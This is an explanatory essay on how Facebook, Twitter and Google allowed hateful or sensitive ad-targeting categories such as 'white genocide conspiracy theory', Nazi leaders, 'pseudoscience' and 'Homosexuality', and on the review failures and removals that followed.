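An allowlist would be hard to apply to search keywords, since much of the value of search advertising lies in phrases nobody has listed in advance. That leaves a blocklist and control over keyword suggestions, which a platform can restrict without limiting what advertisers type. Not every advertiser who buys a hateful keyword is hateful. A charity that wants to answer people who search for "why do jews ruin everything" would choose the same phrase as someone who wants to recruit them, and a reviewer could distinguish the two only by their ads. Ad review for keywords therefore has to catch much of what category review might catch on Facebook.

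On Twitter, now called X, advertisers could use a keyword to reach people who had searched for it, recently tweeted it, or engaged with a tweet containing it. The Daily Beast's *Twitter Says It Fixed 'Bug' That Let Marketers Target People* reports that the ad tool estimated an audience of 26.3 million users for "wetback", a slur against Mexicans, 18.6 million for "Nazi" and 14.5 million for the N-word. The Daily Beast compared these figures with Facebook's audience of under 2,300, but Facebook counted only people who had described themselves in those terms, while Twitter's estimate could include anyone arguing about the news a month after neo-Nazis marched in Charlottesville. Twitter's estimates were probably also loose, since it is hard to believe that "wetback" had a larger audience than "Nazi".

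Twitter said that the words had been on its blocklist for several years and that a bug had let the campaigns through. When The Daily Beast tried some of them again, nobody saw the ads.

In January 2020 the BBC repeated the exercise with other words. *Twitter apologises for letting people target posts at neo-Nazis and homophobes* (Griffin, 2020) reports that Twitter accepted "neo-Nazi", with an estimated UK audience of 67,000 to 81,000, along with "white supremacists", "transphobic" and "anti-gay". A set of four keywords based on "islamophobic" could reach 92,900 to 114,000 users. Twitter apologised, called it an error and said that it continuously updated its list of banned terms. If "Nazi" had been on that list for years, as Twitter said in 2017, the company could easily have thought to add "neo-Nazi".

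As with Facebook's inferred interests, these audiences probably included many critics of the views in question. SiliconANGLE's *Investigation shows Twitter allowed 'neo-Nazi' keyword to be used by advertisers* (2020) notes that the people the BBC reached may not have held those views. The keyword "islamophobic" would have been a poor way for an advertiser to find bigots.

In its other, more worrying test, the BBC aimed an ad at people aged 13 to 24 using the terms "anorexic", "bulimic", "anorexia" and "bulimia". The potential audience was about 20,000, according to SiliconANGLE. The ad reached 255 people and 14 clicked on it before it came down. None of the four words is a slur, but a seller of diet pills could use them to find teenagers with eating disorders.

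## The "white genocide conspiracy theory" category that reviewers approved, 2018

Facebook's software generated the "white genocide conspiracy theory" category, and a person at the company approved it. Facebook therefore could not attribute the category to its users, as it could with "Jew hater", a phrase ProPublica found in 2017 that users had typed themselves.

### The purchase and the apology

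The gunman who attacked the Pittsburgh synagogue on October 27, 2018, told officers after his arrest that Jews were committing genocide against his people, according to the criminal complaint quoted in SPLC's *Analyzing a terrorist's social media manifesto* (2018). The white genocide theory similarly claims that outside forces are trying to exterminate the white race. People soon linked him to an account on Gab, a smaller network where users could post hate speech freely.

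Within days, The Intercept repeated ProPublica's method and searched Facebook's ad tool for hateful categories. Its article opens by describing a ready-made category of 168,000 people who had "expressed an interest or like pages related to" the white genocide conspiracy theory. The Memex blog post *How Facebook's advertising machine enables 'custom audiences' that include anti-semites* reproduces this opening.

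The category's name reads like the title of an encyclopaedia article, so it may have come from the Wikipedia-based dictionary in Facebook's 2011 patent filing. It probably didn't come from people who believe in white genocide, since they don't usually call it a conspiracy theory.

Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* reports that about 157,000 of the 168,000 users in the category were outside the United States, mainly in Africa and Asia, and that it was unclear how many were bots. About 11,000, or 7%, were in the United States. Some of the rest may have been South Africans arguing over the false claim that white farmers there face a genocide, but this wouldn't explain the users in Asia. Some may also have been fake accounts or users labelled by mistake, so the total is a poor guide to how many people believed the theory.

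The Intercept used the category to promote two articles in a campaign named "White Supremacy — Test", and Facebook approved the ads. When the reporters asked for comment, the company deleted the category, took down the ads and apologised. The BBC's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'* reports that Damian Collins, who chaired the British parliamentary committee responsible for digital media, complained that Facebook had once again acted only after somebody else pointed out the problem. A year earlier, Sandberg had conceded that this was also true of the "Jew hater" category.

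### What Facebook admitted

Facebook's spokesman Osborne said that people approve every new interest and that a mix of automated and human review had produced this one. He added, "We are ultimately responsible for the segments we make available in our systems," according to the NZ Herald. Facebook also confirmed to Gizmodo that the term had passed its review in August 2018 and called the approval a mistake.

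The date matters because Facebook's 2017 promise of human review covered new targeting options. If the interest was new in August, it went through the human review Facebook had promised about eleven months earlier. The August review may instead have been a second look at an older interest, but that is no better, because it means a reviewer examined a category already available to advertisers and left it there.

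According to the BBC, Facebook insisted that the case differed from the 2017 one because an algorithm, rather than users, had created the category. In 2017 it had defended itself by saying "there's no algorithm involved". Both statements may be accurate, but together they make a weak defence, because harmful names had reached the menu by both routes and both relied on a person to read the name and reject it.

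It is still impossible to say why that person failed to do so in August, because as of 2026 Meta has not published the instructions its category reviewers follow, how long they spend on each item or what they see on screen. The reviewer may have misunderstood the phrase, correctly applied a lax rule or clicked through a long queue, and each problem would need a different remedy.

Facebook's rules on ordinary posts may help explain the approval. The company had long banned white supremacist content, but it did not ban support for white nationalism and white separatism until March 2019, according to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook bans white nationalist posts, prominent right-wing and other figures*. A reviewer who applied those rules to the category in August 2018 and classed the theory as white nationalism might have found no rule against it. But Osborne said the category had violated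 Facebook's advertising principles, so by the company's account the reviewer already had grounds to refuse it.

### The 5,000 options removed in the same month

In its defence, Facebook reminded Gizmodo that it had removed 5,000 problematic targeting options in August. It announced the removal on August 21, and the options disappeared from new campaigns on September 4 and from existing ones on October 1, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Eliminates 5,000 Ad Targeting Options To Pull The Plug On Prejudice*.

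The removal addressed a different harm. Nearly all of the 5,000 options were for excluding people, a spokesperson told Quartz (*Facebook is nixing more than 5,000 ad targeting options*). A landlord could no longer hide an ad from everyone interested in Passover, but any advertiser could still choose to reach those people. Digiday's *Facebook moves to cut 5,000 targeting options but ad buyers see workarounds* reports that advertisers would also lose the ability to include such terms, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement. A week before the announcement, the US housing department had filed a complaint accusing Facebook of enabling this sort of exclusion. Facebook denied any connection, according to Vanian's *Facebook to Eliminate More Than 5,000 Ad Targeting Options* (2018).

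Staff looking for ways that advertisers could exclude religious and ethnic minorities would search for terms such as "Passover", "Buddhism" and "Native American culture". They would have had little reason to pick out "white genocide conspiracy theory", because the danger there was that advertisers could use the category to reach people. The clean-up is therefore almost no evidence of how well Facebook screened for hateful categories, even though it happened in the same month that reviewers approved one.

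Outsiders couldn't check the work because Facebook named only a handful of the options. It told ProPublica that a full list might help bad actors game the system. That worry is reasonable for a blocklist, since people can see from a list of forbidden words which ones to avoid, but it is less convincing for options that Facebook had already shown to every advertiser.

The company also told AdExchanger that losing 5,000 options wouldn't meaningfully affect the total, which it kept secret. 5,000 is about 2% of the 240,000 attributes that Chouaki and colleagues later counted. Many of the remaining options probably weren't much use. Jeanne Bright, an executive at the advertising agency Essence, told AdExchanger about a healthcare client that wanted to reach people interested in diabetes. The tool offered four options, including "diabetes in cats", but none for ordinary diabetes in humans.

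### How the approved category weakened ad review

Two people at Facebook seem to have made the wrong decision, one by accepting the category in August and the other, in the advertising department, by later approving a campaign that used it. The evidence that a person approved the campaign is weaker, because the BBC attributes that claim to The Intercept alone. Meta now describes ad review as mostly automated, so if a person did review this campaign, something may have flagged it for closer attention.

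Facebook told The Intercept that the targeting hadn't technically broken its advertising policies "because it was based on a category Facebook itself created", in wording that Gizmodo quotes. Together with Osborne's statement, this means the category violated the company's principles, but advertisers who used it did not break its policies.

That is a fair rule for deciding whether to punish an advertiser, since someone who picks an item from Facebook's own menu can reasonably assume that Facebook allows it. But an ad can do damage even when the advertiser has broken no rule, so this is a bad way to decide whether an ad should run. Facebook treated these as separate questions once reporters called, when it took down ads that by its own reasoning were within the rules.

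The ads promoted news articles, so their text gave the ad reviewer little cause for concern. The only serious objection was to the audience, which a colleague had approved in August. The campaign's name, "White Supremacy — Test", should have been a warning if the reviewer saw it. But advertisers name campaigns for their own records, and Facebook hasn't disclosed whether reviewers see those names, so the name is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems.

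Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of this dependence. Suppose category review misses one harmful category in ten, and ad review, judging the audience afresh, would also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful category in a hundred gets past both. But if ad reviewers accept any category on the menu, they catch none of the ones that category review missed, and one in ten still gets through.

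Telling ad reviewers to question the targeting categories on offer would help only if they were good at spotting hate, and there is reason to doubt that they are. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight ads containing hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, according to TRT World's *Facebook fails to detect hate speech against Rohingya*, and the group withdrew them before they ran. The hatred was in the text of the ads, so an earlier approval of a targeting category cannot explain the failure.

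Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness admitted that eight ads was a small sample but concluded that the overwhelming majority of hate speech would probably get through. The test supports a slightly weaker claim. An approval rate of 69% would still be terrible for ads calling for killings, but at that rate Facebook would approve all eight about one time in 20.

Stricter ad review can also block ads that should run. Shortly after apologising for the white genocide ads, Facebook apologised for blocking an anti-abortion ad that endorsed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican candidate for the Senate, according to the NZ Herald.

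### Lectures, news and recruitment

Facebook told Gizmodo that advertisers had primarily used the category "reasonably", and gave the example of a university lecture on conspiracy culture in America. Osborne also mentioned news coverage. The company published no figures, and "primarily" allows for other uses that it didn't describe.

The lecture is an odd example because the category was so small. It contained about 11,000 Americans, or roughly one in 30,000, so a metropolitan area of three million would have about 100 of them if they were spread evenly. A university could hardly fill a hall by advertising to so few people. It might have combined the category with broader ones or advertised an online lecture, but then the category was probably a small part of its audience, and the university could have done without it.

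News organisations have a somewhat better case, since people who follow a subject are more likely to read an article about it. But these organisations can also find readers through broader interests such as politics.

The best argument for keeping the category is that charities could use it for counter-speech, meaning messages that answer a hateful idea. They have few other ways to find people who are starting to believe the white genocide theory. Meta (2021) defended its detailed categories partly by arguing that they help non-profits and social causes reach the people most likely to support and benefit from them. An anti-racist charity would want to reach people who might benefit from its message because they don't yet support it. The category also contained the theory's critics, so the charity would waste some of its money on users who already agreed with its message.

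As with hateful search keywords, extremist recruiters want to reach the same people as the charity, and extremists buy Facebook ads. Three local branches of the Proud Boys, a violent far-right group, had sponsored ads there, according to Truthout. A white nationalist candidate for the US House of Representatives paid for an ad promoting a prominent neo-Nazi's podcast, as Kotch (2018) reported in *Facebook Took Money From White Nationalist Candidate to Promote Neo-Nazi Podcast*, only weeks after the apology. These reports don't establish which categories the buyers chose, so they can't show that anyone used this one to recruit.

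Later campaigns for a related idea, the "great replacement" theory, suggest that large-scale propagandists may not need a niche category. In *Facebook profited from ads promoting white supremacist "great replacement" theory*, Media Matters counted at least 50 ads by right-wing political candidates. In *Manufacturing the Great Replacement*, Jones and Dsouza trace a covert campaign that had spent more than $1.2 million on Meta ads by July 2024 and was still running in 2026. They count over half a billion recorded exposures in more than 20 countries. Deleting a category of 168,000 people would hardly slow such a campaign, because it is trying to persuade the general public, but it could still hinder a small group trying to recruit a few new members.

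The category is also open to objection regardless of who bought the ads, because Facebook was charging advertisers to reach people interested in a racist theory. Even a respectable ad can do harm if the wrong people see it. In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found that searching Facebook for certain groups with "Ku Klux Klan" in their names brought up ads for Black churches, so Facebook was pointing out those churches to someone looking for the Klan. Search ads work differently from interest categories, but the risk is similar.

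Facebook could have settled much of this from its own records, which showed which campaigns had used the category, who paid for them, how much they spent and what the ads said. Counting those campaigns by purpose would show whether "primarily" meant a slim majority of them or nearly all.

Whether Facebook was right to delete the category depends on how much each kind of buyer lost, not just on the share of reasonable uses. Facebook could have measured this by following the same advertisers after the deletion. If newspapers found similar readers at a similar price while extremists had to pay more, the deletion was clearly right. If extremists switched easily to a category like "South Africa" and only charities lost their audience, the deletion may have made things worse. Facebook has released no such comparison.

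Without it, the better guide is the standard Facebook set in its August announcement. Facebook acknowledged that advertisers had used the 5,000 options legitimately, but said that "minimizing the risk of abuse is more important", according to Social Media Today. It also told ProPublica that advertisers hadn't widely used those options to discriminate. If that risk was enough to remove the option to exclude people interested in Buddhism, a few lectures and news articles were a poor reason to keep "white genocide conspiracy theory". Facebook could have allowed for counter-speech by opening the category only to organisations it had vetted.

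## Nazi leaders, neo-Nazi music and pseudoscience: harmful categories left in the system, 2019 and 2020

A few months after Facebook deleted the category "white genocide conspiracy theory", a punk musician in Los Angeles typed "black metal" into its ad tool to advertise a concert by his band and a black metal group. The tool suggested that he also target people interested in "National Socialist black metal", a neo-Nazi offshoot of the genre. That category had a potential audience in the hundreds of thousands. Facebook removed it after he complained. He also tipped off the Los Angeles Times, which started looking for more such categories.

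### What the Los Angeles Times could buy

In February 2019 Facebook let the newspaper aim ads at people interested in Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS, and Josef Mengele, the doctor who experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It also approved an ad for fans of Skrewdriver, a British white supremacist punk band with a song called "White Power". The ads cost $25 in total and reached 4,153 people in 24 hours.

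Some more obvious searches found nothing:

| Term | Result in the ad tool |
|---|---|
| Nazi | nothing |
| Hitler | nothing |
| Holocaust | nothing |
| white supremacy | nothing |
| Heinrich Himmler | nearly 95,000 people |
| Josef Mengele | 117,150 people, later 127,010 |
| Skrewdriver | 2,120 people |

The newspaper reports that more than a million people were interested in Goebbels or in Mussolini's National Fascist Party, but gives no separate figure for Goebbels. It also says that each of the three Nazi leaders had an audience in the hundreds of thousands, which contradicts its own figure for Himmler.

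Facebook said its software had created the categories from activity such as liking or commenting on ads and joining groups. Many of the people interested in Mengele had probably watched a documentary or read about the war. Skrewdriver had by far the smallest audience of the three in the table, but probably the highest share of sympathisers, because few people come across an obscure racist band while learning about history. Audience size is therefore a poor guide to which category a reviewer should worry about most.

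Spokesman Joe Osborne said that most of the options broke Facebook's policies and "should have been caught and removed sooner". Facebook also said that advertisers had seldom used them and that the few ads it found linked to historical content, but it gave no further details. The newspaper's own ads showed only its logo or the word "test", so the separate team that reviews ads had nothing objectionable to find and, as in 2018, the ads could have been stopped only if someone had rejected the categories earlier.

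The ads appeared inside articles from publishers including CNN, Breitbart and a page called Pupper Doggo. Oren Segal of the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors anti-Semitism, worried that extremists could use such placements to reach ordinary news readers. The newspaper had aimed its ads at people already in the categories, so a random reader was unlikely to see them. But someone with a purely historical interest in Goebbels, who might never have visited an extremist page, could have seen a recruiter's ad in a news article.

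### Why "Hitler" was blocked and "Goebbels" was not

These results suggest that Facebook used a blocklist, although it could have produced the same effect by deleting categories one at a time. Neither "Joseph Goebbels" nor "National Socialist black metal" contains any of the four search terms that returned nothing. "Nazi" is short for the German word for "National Socialist", a connection that people recognize but that software can't detect if it only compares letters.

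The obvious remedy is to add more names to the blocklist, which would have been easy for the leading Nazis because a history textbook would have supplied dozens. If Facebook had built its topics as its 2011 patent filing proposed, with every entry placed under a broader one, staff could also have blocked everything under "Nazism" at once. That might still have missed Skrewdriver if its entry sat under British punk bands. A reviewer who didn't know the band could easily take its name for a misspelling of "screwdriver".

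Blocking a word also affects advertisers with good reasons to use it. A museum couldn't use the word "Holocaust" to target people interested in the subject, even though any advertiser could still target people interested in Josef Mengele, who ran experiments at Auschwitz.

Google had similar trouble with the words advertisers could use to find YouTube videos for their ads. The news site The Markup compiled 86 hate-related terms with the help of experts for *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021). Google blocked "KKK", but more than two-thirds of the terms still brought up videos. The reporters also got around the blocks on all but three of the blocked phrases, according to The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021). YouTube then added some, but not all, of the missing terms to its blocklist.

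Experts chose those terms because they were hateful, so the result measures how much known hate vocabulary the blocklist missed, not how often advertisers typed it. The list also blocked harmless searches. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reports that Google refused "Muslim fashion" but initially allowed "Christian fashion" and "Jewish fashion". It also accepted the anti-Muslim terms "White sharia" and "civilization jihad".

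### From Skrewdriver to "Nationalism"

Skrewdriver's 2,120 fans were too few for an ad, so the tool prompted the Los Angeles Times to add more categories and suggested some. The first was Thor Steinar, a clothing brand that the German parliament bans because of its association with neo-Nazism. The next was "NPD Group", the name of an American market research firm. NPD is also the German abbreviation for the far-right National Democratic Party, which ProPublica had used to enlarge its audience in 2017. Later suggestions included "Flüchtlinge", German for "refugees", and "Nationalism".

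Facebook refused to remove the last three, saying they complied with its policies. This is reasonable for two of them, since a refugee charity in Germany would naturally choose "Flüchtlinge" and a publisher of history books might choose "Nationalism". Facebook said it had found that the users in the third, "NPD Group", were actually interested in the market research firm.

If the category referred to the market research firm NPD, it is odd that the tool suggested it to someone who had chosen a neo-Nazi band and a neo-Nazi clothing brand. According to *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018), the tool suggests categories with similar audiences. For Townhall.com, whose audience was 79.5% very conservative by Facebook's classification, it suggested RedState, at 84.3%. Followers of a market research firm do not obviously resemble people who buy Thor Steinar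 jackets. The software may have confused the two NPDs, much as it listed fruit as an interest of someone who had visited Apple's Page.

Facebook's finding could also be true of nearly everyone in the category, and the suggestion could still reflect a real link to the far right. In *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) propose judging an audience by the people in it, regardless of category names. They compare the share of people with a sensitive trait who end up in the audience with the share of people without the trait who do, and the same comparison can be applied to Skrewdriver fans.

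Suppose 5% of the band's 2,120 fans had the "NPD Group" label, perhaps because they had posted about the party, and 0.1% of 100 million other users had it. Fans of the band would be 50 times as likely as other users to have the label, which is a good reason for software to suggest it. But the category would contain 106 fans and 100,000 other people. Facebook could check the whole category and truthfully report that it was about market research.

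A reviewer who sees one label at a time can't detect this sort of link, because it lies in the overlap between two audiences. The reviewer also can't see which category the advertiser started from, and choosing "Flüchtlinge" after "charity" is different from choosing it after Skrewdriver. Advertisers can require people to match several categories, so they can narrow a large, respectable group to the few members they want.

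One hostile advertiser, the Internet Research Agency, seems to have used combinations of this kind. The agency was a Russian organisation that used Facebook to inflame American political disputes. Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 64% of its most widely seen ads combined at least three categories that the tool suggested for one another. One ad used 13 interests, including Islam, Ramadan and Islamism, and the tool suggested each in response to another on the list. The overlap doesn't prove that the agency followed the suggestions, since anyone trying to reach Muslims would think of Ramadan.

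Checking every suggestion by hand would be impractical. With 240,000 categories and 30 suggestions for each, there are up to 7.2 million pairings, which would take one person about 60 years of full-time work at a minute each. Starting from the categories that reviewers had already rejected would be much faster. Someone who had just deleted Skrewdriver could have checked its 30 suggestions in half an hour and found Thor Steinar among the first. The newspaper used the suggestion tool to enlarge a neo-Nazi audience, and reviewers could have used it just as well to find categories to delete. Meta's tool still makes such suggestions in 2026, so its reviewers could do this today.

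### "Vaccine controversies"

The ad tool's suggestions can also lead advertisers from a doubtful category to a vulnerable audience. In November 2018 the New Statesman (2018) found that Facebook was offering "vaccine controversies" as an interest and suggesting that advertisers combine it with new parents, parents of toddlers and parents of older children. No reviewer would object to "new parents" on its own, since it is very useful to ordinary advertisers such as pram sellers.

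The New Statesman published its finding on the day Britain's advertising regulator banned a Facebook ad by Larry Cook, an American anti-vaccination campaigner. The ad showed a baby who appeared to have died after being vaccinated. A post in Cook's Facebook group, which had more than 146,000 members, said that donations would pay for ads aimed at parents "so they would see death after death after death". The magazine doesn't report which categories Cook used, so it is unclear whether he needed this one, but the case shows that someone who could misuse it was already buying ads on Facebook.

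In February 2019 the Guardian also found that advertisers could reach people interested in "vaccine controversies". The same month Renée DiResta, who had run a pro-vaccination campaign in California, pointed out that Facebook offered interests named after anti-vaccine figures and groups. She noted in posts reproduced in Nieman Lab's *If Facebook wants to stop the spread of anti-vaxxers* (2019) that one of these audiences was tiny. Her campaign had looked for an equivalent category of vaccination supporters and found none.

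On March 7, about four months after the New Statesman's article, Bickert (2019) announced in *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* that Facebook had removed "vaccine controversies" and related targeting options. Facebook may not have known about the article, but if it did, publication alone wasn't enough to make it act.

### "Pseudoscience" and the radiation-blocking hat

On April 16, 2020, Aaron Sankin of The Markup saw a Facebook ad for a hat that would supposedly protect his head from mobile phone radiation. He opened Facebook's explanation of the ad and read that Lambs, the hat's maker, was trying to reach people interested in "Pseudoscience". Some people were then blaming the Covid-19 pandemic on 5G phone masts, and vandals in Britain had set fire to at least 20 of them.

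The Markup's *Probing Facebook's Misinformation Machine* (2020) recounts that his colleague Maddy Varner then bought an ad aimed at that category. The tool estimated the audience at more than 78 million people, and Facebook approved the ad. Sankin asked the company about the category on a Monday morning, and by Wednesday evening Facebook had removed it.

Lambs' chief executive, Art Menard de Calenge, told The Markup that Facebook, not his company, had chosen the category. In its explanation of the ad, Facebook attributed the choice to Lambs. Menard de Calenge had a reason to deny paying to reach believers in pseudoscience, but Facebook did sometimes show ads to people outside the categories an advertiser had picked. If he was right, Facebook's explanation was misleading, and removing "pseudoscience" from advertisers' options might not have stopped the software from using the same label to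 decide who saw the hat ad.

Facebook had put Sankin himself in the pseudoscience category. He said in Gizmodo's *Facebook Pulls Down 'Interested in Pseudoscience' Ad Category* that the reason might have been the coronavirus conspiracy groups he had joined for his reporting, or his research into an earlier conspiracy theory. He couldn't tell which, because Facebook didn't disclose why or when it had assigned him the interest.

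### Old approvals and new meanings

Facebook had a "pseudoscience" category by late 2016, when ProPublica used a browser extension to collect 52,235 interests that Facebook had assigned to users. The collection, which ProPublica describes in *Facebook Ad Categories*, also included "New World Order (conspiracy theory)", "Chemtrail conspiracy theory" and "Vaccine controversies". By April 2020 those three were no longer in the ad tool, but advertisers could still target "pseudoscience".

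In 2017 Facebook promised human review of new targeting options, but "pseudoscience" and "vaccine controversies" already existed by then. The categories for Nazi leaders may also have existed, or a reviewer may have approved them after the promise. The Los Angeles Times doesn't report when Facebook created them.

The gap in the promise is only part of the explanation, because Facebook had reviewed some of its old categories. Its spokeswoman said that "pseudoscience" should have been removed in a previous review, according to Reuters' *Facebook removes pseudoscience ad targeting category* (2020). In a 2017 post reprinted in MarTech's *Facebook will add 'more human review' of ad-targeting options*, Sheryl Sandberg blamed that year's failure partly on how rarely people used the offensive terms. That excuse is hard to apply to "pseudoscience", which contained about 3% of Facebook's users. If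 staff had reviewed the old interests in order of audience size, starting with the largest, they should have reached it early.

Reviewers might still have approved the "pseudoscience" category. The rule that Dunn set out in 2017 barred targeting based on content that attacks people for traits such as race, religion or disability, and the term does not attack anyone. A reviewer in 2017 could have imagined an audience for horoscopes and ghost hunts, and would have been right under the rule to keep the category.

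The pandemic made the pseudoscience label much more dangerous. Kate Starbird, who studies online conspiracy theories at the University of Washington, told The Markup that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to be convinced by others. By the spring of 2020, people interested in pseudoscience were an obvious target for anyone selling a false cure. Facebook's ad review was a weak safeguard. It approved seven test ads that Consumer Reports had filled with false claims, including that small daily doses of bleach would keep people healthy.

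An approval from 2016 or 2017 therefore didn't show whether a category was safe in 2020. The people in a category can also change. The audience for the Mengele category grew by 8% while the Los Angeles Times was reporting its story. A yearly review would catch such slow changes, but a pandemic calls for an immediate search for categories that a seller of fake medicine might want. Facebook paused some other interests while it evaluated its list, and Reuters noticed that "conspiracy theory" had disappeared, but the company confirmed the pause only after The Markup had bought its ad.

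Outsiders found the problem in each case, two of them by luck. The musician was promoting a concert, and Sankin happened to see an ad for a hat. Facebook's public library of ads didn't disclose how advertisers had targeted them, so The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, concluded that the best way to find such categories was to keep buying ads in bizarre ones and asking readers for tips.

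## Sensitive traits and the categories Meta removed in 2022

Anyone who read the categories "Jew hater" and "Josef Mengele" should have been alarmed, and even "pseudoscience" hinted at a problem. A reviewer would see no such warning in "homosexuality", which companies that sell gay travel or dating have an ordinary reason to use. The danger is that somebody could misuse a list of the people who have the label.

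### Labels that can endanger people

Cuevas and colleagues found that 2.08% of Saudi users, or 540,000 people, had the interest "Homosexuality". Their list of countries where gay people may face the death penalty also includes Nigeria, where 620,000 users had the interest, and Afghanistan, where 12.31% did, about twice the share in Europe. The Afghan share is unlikely to reflect how many Afghans are gay, so the label was probably a poor guide to users' orientation there, but that did not make it less dangerous.

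Facebook doesn't give advertisers the names of the people in a category, but an advertiser can get some of them by aiming an ad at the category and linking it to a page that tricks visitors into entering their personal details. Facebook has probably put anyone who does so in that category. González Cabañas and colleagues estimated that this could cost as little as €0.015 per person, and the follow-up study gives a range of up to €1.50, depending on how many people fall for the trick. A list of 10,000 names would therefore cost between €150 and €15,000. These are rough estimates, but a police force could easily afford even the higher one.

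In 2018 the Danish broadcaster DR revealed that Facebook also had an interest called "treason". Experts told DR that the Russian authorities could have used it to locate about 65,000 users, according to The Express Tribune. South China Morning Post's *Facebook to stop telling advertisers which users are interested in treason* reports that experts feared intelligence services in authoritarian states would treat the label as a sign of subversion. Facebook said it had included the category because of treason's historical significance and removed it because treason is illegal.

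Illegality was an odd reason for a good decision, because the experts were worried about what a government might do to the 65,000, not whether those people had broken the law. By that standard, Facebook should also have withdrawn "Homosexuality" wherever homosexuality is illegal. The interest was still available in those countries the following February, so Cuevas and colleagues urged Facebook to withdraw it there.

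A label can also hurt people without putting them at legal risk. The same researchers cite a Washington Post journalist who kept receiving pregnancy ads after her baby was stillborn. They suspect that Facebook had given her the interest "Pregnancy" or something similar. Almost 15% of users had the "Pregnancy" label.

Facebook's advertising rules restricted how an ad was worded but let advertisers target people by sensitive traits. González Cabañas and colleagues describe a rule that banned "Are you gay?" and allowed "Gay dating online now", because only the question implied that the advertiser knew something about the reader. An advertiser could aim either ad at the same people, so the rule mostly spared users the discomfort of noticing why they had been chosen.

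### How twelve researchers judged 4,452 interests

To count the people with such labels, the team at Carlos III University in Madrid first had to decide which of Facebook's interests were sensitive. It had collected about 126,000 interests through its browser extension. Sorting them at ten seconds each would have taken one person 44 working days, so the researchers used software to shorten the list.

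The researchers compiled 264 keywords on politics, religion, health, ethnicity and sexuality, partly from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Their software compared every interest with every keyword, scored their similarity in meaning from 0 to 1, and kept each interest's highest score. Names such as "Angela Merkel" don't resemble any political term, so where Facebook had attached a clarifying note to an interest, such as "Politician", the software scored the note instead. They kept the 4,452 interests that scored at least 0.6.

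Twelve panellists, all academics or doctoral students with some knowledge of privacy, then judged these interests by hand. Five panellists voted on each interest, placing it under one of the five sensitive headings, "Other" or "Not known". If at least three chose a sensitive heading, the interest went on the final list of 2,092.

| Votes for a sensitive heading | Interests | On the final list? |
|---|---|---|
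| 0 | 1,054 | no |
| 1 | 767 | no |
| 2 | 539 | no |
| 3 | 422 | yes |
| 4 | 449 | yes |
| 5 | 1,221 | yes |

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The panel scored 0.94, which is almost perfect. This score covers only how the panel sorted interests already on the final list under headings, a fairly easy task because people seldom confuse topics such as religion and disease.

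The panellists found it much harder to agree on whether an interest was sensitive at all. By the same calculation from the votes in the table, two panellists judging the same interest agreed about 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. That is roughly 26 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, a kappa of 0.52. The panel split on 2,177 interests, nearly half of those it saw, and the classification of 961 of them would have changed if one panellist had voted differently. Another twelve researchers might have produced a list several hundred interests longer or shorter.

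More than half of the final list (58.3%) was political, with religion at 20.8% and health at 18.2%. Only about 30 interests concerned sexuality, and even fewer concerned ethnicity. The list probably leaves out many sensitive interests, because nobody reviewed the 122,000 that the software had discarded. For example, a television programme popular with gay viewers might score low against every keyword and be discarded.

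### Two-thirds of users

The researchers then looked up in Facebook's ad tool how many people had at least one of the listed interests. The first study, from January 2018, found that 73% of Facebook users in the European Union did, or 40% of the EU population. The second, from February 2019, found that 67% of users across 197 countries did, ranging from 37% in Equatorial Guinea to 82% in Malta.

These figures depend on a broad definition of what is sensitive, so the second study also used a much stricter list. An expert from Spain's data protection authority confirmed 15 interests as clearly sensitive under European law, including "Homosexuality", "Judaism" and "Suicide prevention". A third of users worldwide still had at least one of them. Some people would dispute that a few of the 15, such as "Veganism", are sensitive. The list also included "Nationalism", which Facebook told the Los Angeles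 Times that same month it would keep.

EU users of the browser extension had added only 0.03% of their sensitive interests themselves. Facebook had assigned 81% because of a like and 16% because of a click on an ad. Comments, posts and reactions, which feature prominently in Facebook's patents, accounted for just 0.26%.

The team also spent €35 on three ad campaigns aimed at religious, political and sexual interests in Germany, Spain, France and Italy. The ads reached 26,458 people, which showed that Facebook was selling access to these groups as well as storing the labels.

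The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of sensitive data, took effect in May 2018, between the two studies. Five months later, the share of EU users with a sensitive interest had fallen by three percentage points. By February 2019, most of that drop had reversed, leaving the share only 1% lower than before the law. In 13 of the 28 countries, it had risen. Advertisers could still choose 2,067 of the 2,092 interests.

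The 25 categories Facebook had removed included some of the most obvious ones, such as "Islam", "Quran", "Christianity", "Communism" and "Socialism". The total barely changed because the researchers counted every user with at least one sensitive interest. A user who lost "Christianity" still counted if they kept "Bible", which almost 10% of users worldwide had. The measure is therefore a good test of whether deleting a few labels puts many people out of advertisers' reach, but a poor test of how hard Facebook tried to remove sensitive categories.

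### The removal of January 2022

On November 9, 2021, Facebook, whose parent company had just taken the name Meta, announced a much larger removal, covering thousands of options, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook plans to remove thousands of sensitive ad-targeting options* (2021). *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021), Meta's instructions to developers, describes the affected options as those for causes, organisations and public figures related to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. Its examples include "Chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays", "Catholic Church" and "LGBT culture". Most campaigns that already used such options could keep running until March 17, 2022.

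Meta defined the group as topics that people "may perceive as sensitive". This is a more useful test than the one it had applied to "treason", because it depends on how the people given the label might feel about it. But the Madrid panel shows how much people can differ over which topics are sensitive, and Meta didn't publish its criteria or a full list. It also removed options that few advertisers chose at the same time, so the number of removals doesn't measure how many sensitive categories it had been selling.

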